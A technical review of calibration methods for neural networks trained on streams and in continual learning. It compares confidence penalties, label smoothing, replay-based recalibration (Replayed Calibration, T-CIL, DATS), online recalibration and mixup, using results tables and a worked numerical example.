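Wolfe and Kyrillidis (2022), in *Cold Start Streaming Learning for Deep Networks*, define streaming learning as training in which each example arrives once, in arbitrary order, and the model can be evaluated at any time. Much research uses a slower set-up in which a large batch of data, such as over 100,000 images from 100 new classes, must arrive before the model trains on it for many passes.

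In a stable stream, all the examples come from the same distribution, and in a single pass the network can't have memorised an example's label before seeing it. Cross-entropy should therefore leave little overconfidence for a penalty to correct, as with the models trained on massive datasets that Błasiok and colleagues discuss.

In continual learning, the data distribution changes as new classes appear and old ones stop arriving. A network that trains only on the new classes soon misclassifies the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This drift also harms models that have stopped learning. In *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science* (2025), a fixed model's calibration error was about 3% on familiar data and 22% on later data. The model predicted a continuous quantity, so the error concerns its uncertainty ranges rather than class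 probabilities.

Replay, a common defence against forgetting, stores old examples and mixes some into each batch. But it also brings memorisation back, because the network trains on the stored examples many times. In *T-CIL*, Hwang, Kim and Whang (2025) found that a network with replay classified nearly all its stored CIFAR-100 images correctly but was much less accurate on new images of the old classes.

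### The argument for self-calibration and its weak points

Besides acting in every update, a training penalty leaves all the labelled data free for training.

Holding data back from training can make a model perform worse. When Hwang and colleagues reserved a quarter of the replay memory for validation, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 56.3% to 53.6%. *Field-aware Calibration* (Pan, Ao and colleagues, 2020) compared training on all the data with holding some back for recalibration, using advertising and loan data. Training on everything ranked cases better but sometimes gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Common recalibration methods could also make the probabilities worse when the held-out data did not resemble the test data.

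On a one-pass stream, a system can use each example as held-out data for recalibration before training on it, so no examples need to be kept out of training. The system predicts, waits for the label, uses the prediction and label to update a temperature, and then trains on the example. This method can't measure calibration on forgotten classes that no longer appear in the stream.

Wang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 suggest that a fixed-strength penalty that suits the start of a stream will probably be too strong once the model's accuracy has risen.

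The penalty also acts only on the data in the current batch. Suppose a network learns to classify cats and dogs, then trains only on foxes and wolves with label smoothing at ε = 0.1. The smoothed target assigns a probability of 0.925 to the labelled class and 0.025 to each of the other three. If the network forgets cats completely, it may classify a cat as a fox with confidence close to 0.925. Smoothing has limited this confidence, but the loss doesn't tie it to the network's accuracy on cats, which is now zero.

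### The confidence penalty on four changing streams

Li and colleagues tested their claim that self-calibration suits continual learning on four benchmarks:

- Split MNIST has five tasks, each with two classes of handwritten digits.
- Split CIFAR-100 has ten tasks, each with ten classes of photographs.
- EuroSAT has five tasks, each with two types of land use in satellite images.
- Atari has five tasks, one per video game. The network predicts the action that a trained game-playing program would choose.

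The experiments used three training strategies. Naive training learns each task in turn without protection against forgetting. Replay also trains on stored examples. DER++ also stores the logits that the network gave each example when it entered the memory, and penalises later changes to them. The memory held 2,000 or 4,000 examples. Networks trained on all the tasks at once served as a reference. At test time, the networks had to choose among all the classes learned so far, without being told the task.

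The table gives ECE at the end of the stream, averaged over three random seeds, first without the confidence penalty and then with it.

| Benchmark | Joint training | DER++ | Replay | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 4.5% / 2.9% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 3.8% / 3.9% | 70.3% / 67.1% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 14.6% / 15.9% | 36.5% / 38.7% | 38.4% / 39.3% | 72.4% / 70.4% |
| EuroSAT | 4.5% / 3.1% | 11.3% / 10.7% | 11.1% / 9.5% | 76.6% / 74.9% |
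| Atari | 2.2% / 1.9% | 12.5% / 11.7% | 48.9% / 48.7% | 34.6% / 34.5% |

The penalty ran on every stream without modification, but it never changed the ECE of a continually trained network by more than 3.3 points. On Split CIFAR-100, it made calibration slightly worse with both DER++ and replay. Most of the differences were no larger than the variation between seeds. For example, the standard deviation across seeds for DER++ on Split CIFAR-100 was 4.1 points without the penalty.

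The penalty did little to reduce forgetting in the naive networks. On Split MNIST, their accuracy was about 20%, so an ECE of 70% implies an average confidence of around 90%.

The penalty may have been too weak for a fair test. Li and colleagues selected strengths from β = 0.0025 to 0.1, and used β = 0.025 for both DER++ and replay on Split CIFAR-100. At β = 0.025, the formula for clean labels, confidence × logit gap = 1/β, puts the lowest loss at a gap of about 40, where confidence is practically 1. They also did not test label smoothing, focal loss or any penalty that measures calibration error, so their results are evidence about one mild penalty rather than self-calibration in general.

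### Replayed Calibration

The same experiments included temperature scaling and two recalibration methods with more parameters. Vector scaling multiplies each logit by its own factor and adds a constant. Matrix scaling makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the original logits plus a constant, which takes 10,100 parameters for 100 classes.

Recalibration can run after every task, but the newest task's validation data contain none of the old classes. Li and colleagues therefore designed Replayed Calibration, which works as follows:

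1. Before training on a task, set aside 10% or 20% of its labelled data for validation.
2. Train the network on the rest, using replay or another strategy.
3. Fit the recalibration method to the new validation data together with stored validation examples from earlier tasks.
4. Keep some of the new validation examples for later.
5. Start the next task with the fitted temperature or extra layer still in place.

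The table gives ECE and then accuracy for the two class-incremental image benchmarks with the most room for improvement. "Stored" means the method used Replayed Calibration.

| Data and strategy | No calibration | Temperature, newest task only | Temperature, stored | Vector, stored | Matrix, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100, DER++ | 36.5% / 35.2% | 28.4% / 32.8% | 27.5% / 41.8% | 9.6% / 34.3% | 8.5% / 37.3% |
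| Split CIFAR-100, replay | 38.4% / 40.4% | 23.7% / 23.2% | 14.6% / 15.3% | 26.0% / 46.8% | 27.1% / 46.4% |
| EuroSAT, DER++ | 11.3% / 77.4% | 13.0% / 77.1% | 9.0% / 80.8% | 15.5% / 57.8% | 10.9% / 75.1% |
| EuroSAT, replay | 11.1% / 80.6% | 13.0% / 78.0% | 8.2% / 81.7% | 4.7% / 85.0% | 9.5% / 83.7% |

On EuroSAT, fitting a temperature to the newest task alone gave worse calibration than no recalibration. Adding stored examples lowered ECE in 34 of the 36 combinations of benchmark, strategy and recalibration method. On Split CIFAR-100 with DER++, matrix scaling lowered ECE to 8.5%, compared with 38.7% for the confidence penalty.

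The effect on accuracy is harder to predict. Accuracy with replay on Split CIFAR-100 fell from 40% to 15%, even though ordinary temperature scaling can't change a predicted class. Step 5 is probably the reason, because a temperature T in the loss changes the gradient with respect to the original logits to (pₖ − qₖ)/T, which alters all later training. Removing the extra layer before each new task didn't solve the problem, because in a test with matrix scaling the network then forgot what it had learned and had to relearn it.

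Vector and matrix scaling can change predictions. With stored examples, they may correct a bias towards the newest classes, which would explain why accuracy with replay rose to 47%. But matrix scaling is sensitive to the learning rate, and its ECE ranged from 10% to 60% across learning rates in joint training on CIFAR-100.

Replayed Calibration also needs a second store of labelled examples that the network never trains on, in addition to the replay memory.

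### Blended images in a one-pass stream

Wolfe and Kyrillidis report the best calibration figures for training-time methods on a stream, without using a confidence penalty or label smoothing. They train their network on each new image together with a random sample from a replay memory, after strong data augmentation. The augmentation includes mixup, which blends two images and their labels. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has target probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so mixup, like label smoothing, does not reward certainty.

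They averaged ECE over several tests during class-incremental streams.

| Data and starting point | Only random crops and flips | Full augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 16.1% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100, random weights | 14.9% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet | 26.6% | 4.3% |

This is much better evidence for self-calibration than the confidence penalty experiments, although the full augmentation combined several techniques, so mixup may not be solely responsible for the result. The two CIFAR-100 rows also used a large memory of 150 MB, which could hold nearly all 50,000 uncompressed training images, so the network was unlikely to forget much. With 30 MB, about 10,000 images, ECE was still only 3.1% from pretrained weights and 4.0% from random ones. Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100 was harder, with a memory of 4,000 images.

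### How the penalty may reduce forgetting

The confidence penalty may still be worth including for another reason. Cha, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *CPR*, added it to methods that prevent forgetting by protecting important weights. For each new task, the loss is

L = CE(q, p) + β KL(p‖u) + λ Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ′)²

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ′ is its value after the previous task and Ωᵢ estimates how much earlier tasks depend on it. The middle term is the confidence penalty.

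The first argument is that the penalty should help by producing flatter minima. If the loss on an old task stays low when the weights change slightly, more weight settings work for both that task and a new one. A test supported the expectation of flatter minima. When random noise was added to the trained weights, the test loss rose more slowly in the network with the penalty.

The second argument is geometric and concerns the set of classifiers whose average KL divergence from the uniform distribution is below some limit. If the old classifier is in this set and the new one is not, replacing the new classifier with the nearest one in the set brings it closer to the old one, as measured by KL divergence. However, the theorem requires this replacement on the old task's inputs, while the penalty acts on the new task's inputs, so the argument makes the benefit plausible but does not guarantee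 it.

The experiments covered five weight-protecting methods on four image benchmarks, with ten runs each. Adding the confidence penalty raised average accuracy in all 20 comparisons. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the oldest such methods, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 63.3% on CIFAR-100. On Omniglot, a sequence of 50 alphabets, EWC's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 83.9%, and its average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 21.0 to 3.2 points. The other four methods gained only 1.4 to 4.4 points on Omniglot. Label smoothing did slightly worse than the confidence penalty.

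Cha and colleagues told the network which task each test image came from, an easier setting than the one above, and they did not measure calibration. A penalty strong enough to help retention may well harm calibration. For EWC on CIFAR-100, accuracy increased as β rose from 0.1 towards 1. With ten classes per task and clean labels, the loss at β = 1 is lowest at a confidence of 0.48. An engineer who uses the penalty to reduce forgetting may therefore need to recalibrate.

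### Recalibration when old data are scarce

A replay memory usually holds examples that the network has already learned, so a temperature fitted to them would be too low. T-CIL makes these examples harder before using them. After each task, the method

1. fits a temperature to held-out data from the new task;
2. searches for the amount of image distortion at which stored examples from the new task give the same temperature;
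3. applies this amount of distortion to all stored examples, pushing old ones towards the most similar wrong class and new ones towards the least similar;
4. fits the final temperature to the distorted examples.

An image is easier to push into a similar class than a dissimilar one, so the distortion causes more mistakes on old tasks, as forgetting does. On CIFAR-100 with replay, average ECE was 27.7% without recalibration, 16.3% with a temperature fitted to the newest task and 5.7% with T-CIL. ECE rose to 16.4% when Hwang and colleagues instead pushed every example towards its most similar class, so the method depends on treating old and new tasks differently.

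T-CIL uses one temperature for all tasks. Serra and Buettner (2025) showed that the best temperature differs between tasks and is lower for the newest ones. Their method, DATS, computes an average hidden vector for each class and measures its distance from the average vectors of the newest task's classes. The temperature is a linear function of this distance. For each test batch, DATS estimates which classes are most common and applies one temperature to the whole batch.

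They report the average ECE over tasks. The figures in brackets show how recalibration changed the ECE of the newest task, in percentage points.

| Data | No recalibration | Replayed Calibration | T-CIL | DATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 35.6% | 10.0% (+6.4) | 9.6% (+7.1) | 7.6% (−1.3) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.1% | 14.5% (+7.2) | 10.5% (+16.8) | 11.8% (−2.7) |
| Blood cells | 16.5% | 9.9% (+12.5) | 10.1% (+13.3) | 9.9% (+0.2) |
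| Skin lesions | 16.5% | 14.3% (+14.8) | 13.1% (+9.6) | 12.5% (−1.9) |

A shared temperature improves average calibration across tasks by correcting the old ones, but it makes the model underconfident on the newest. DATS mostly avoids this problem, but it needs labelled validation examples from every task and test inputs that arrive in batches from a single task. A clinic that sees common and rare skin lesions on the same day can't easily supply such batches.

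In *MT-CC*, Yun, Choi and Han (2026) choose a temperature for each input instead. A small network sorts predictions into groups, each with its own temperature, using the class probabilities, the gap between the top two logits, and the total probability on old and on new classes. They use half of the validation data to train this network and the other half to set the temperatures. They found that after ten tasks, overconfidence increased with the gap between the top two logits, which did not happen in a network trained on all the classes at once. A single temperature therefore can't fit all predictions, and the same is true of a single ε or β.

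Language models show a similar pattern. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned models on one task after another and studied their prediction sets. For each question, the prediction set lists every answer whose probability exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the set contains the right answer 90% of the time. In the most extreme case, the share of sets containing the right answer fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks, while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

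On a mixed sequence of tasks, coverage still fell by 22 to 30 points with each of ten standard methods for preserving accuracy. Resetting each task's threshold with 200 held-out examples reduced the coverage loss from 33.1 points to 1.8, while using a separate temperature for each task reduced it only to 11.4. Using separate thresholds requires identifying which task each question belongs to.

### Online recalibration with guarantees

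Recalibration can also continue throughout the stream. In *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) study a repeated game. In each round, an existing model predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the algorithm replaces that prediction with its own, and then the true outcome appears. The algorithm learns from the outcome before the next round.

For any small target δ, the algorithm keeps the expected calibration error, computed with each distinct prediction as its own bin, below δ and raises the squared loss by at most δ². The number of rounds needed grows as 1/δ³, which is provably the best possible rate, so halving δ takes eight times as many rounds. The guarantee doesn't require the stream to be stable, and the model's probabilities may depend on everything that happened earlier, so it also covers a model that is still learning.

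The experiments kept the model fixed. On photographs of cats and dogs, with a fifth of the labels flipped in the second half of the stream, recalibration lowered the calibration error to 0.012. On CIFAR-100, with no flipped labels, it reduced the calibration error of the top prediction from 0.233 to 0.031 over a million rounds, while accuracy fell from 65.5% to 64.4%. The theory does not cover this multiclass test, and the stream consisted of the same 10,000 images shown 100 times.

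The guarantee also applies to the whole stream, not to its latest part. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time in the first half of a stream and 90% in the second. A forecaster that always predicts 0.75 has a total calibration error of zero, although its predictions are off by 15 percentage points in each half. *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) improves on worst-case algorithms in a different way, by giving error bounds that tighten when the stream changes less.

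The methods differ most in the data they need:

| Method | Labels and stored data needed for calibration |
|---|---|
| Training penalty | Training labels, and a way to choose the strength |
| Replayed Calibration | Held-out labelled examples from every task |
| T-CIL | Held-out examples from the newest task and stored training examples from all tasks |
| DATS | Held-out examples from every task, and test batches from a single task |
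| Online recalibration | The true outcome after each prediction |

### A stream that improves from 60% to 90%

A simplified example shows how a fixed ε affects calibration on a stable stream. Suppose a ten-class network first trains repeatedly on a small set of examples, which makes it overconfident, and then improves as 300,000 new examples arrive. Suppose also that label smoothing changes the network's confidence from c, its value with ordinary labels, to (1 − ε)c + ε/10, although this is only roughly true of real networks. An engineer chooses ε = 0.2 because it makes average confidence equal accuracy at the start.

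| Accuracy | Confidence, ordinary labels | Confidence, ε = 0.2 | Error with ε = 0.2 | ε that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.5% | 60.0% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 82.0% | 67.6% | −7.4 points | 0.10 |
| 90% | 93.0% | 76.4% | −13.6 points | 0.04 |

At 75% accuracy, the smoothed network is about as underconfident as the ordinary one is overconfident. At 90%, the smoothed network's confidence is off by 13.6 points and the ordinary network's by only 3. The engineer could lower ε during training, but would need fresh labelled predictions to know by how much, and the network would take time to adjust to each new value.

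The same predictions could set a temperature directly. If accuracy rises at a steady rate, it gains one percentage point every 10,000 examples. A temperature fitted to the latest 2,000 predictions, each made before the network trained on that example, would then lag the network's current accuracy by about 0.1 points. Random error in the measured accuracy adds about one point. If labels arrive 50,000 examples late, the lag grows to about five points.

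Smoothing works better than recalibration when the change is abrupt. If accuracy suddenly drops from 90% back to 60% and the confidences stay the same, the recalibrated network is overconfident by about 30 points until enough new labels arrive to recalibrate it, whereas the smoothed network is overconfident by 16 points.

When the stream is stable and labels arrive promptly, ordinary cross-entropy with a regularly updated temperature is the better choice. When old classes stop arriving, recalibration needs stored examples of them. Held-out examples are best, but T-CIL is an option when the memory contains only training examples. A training penalty or mixup makes most sense when privacy or memory limits rule out storing examples, or when labels arrive too late to follow the changes. Its strength should suit the accuracy the model will have during most of its use, rather than its accuracy at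 the start.
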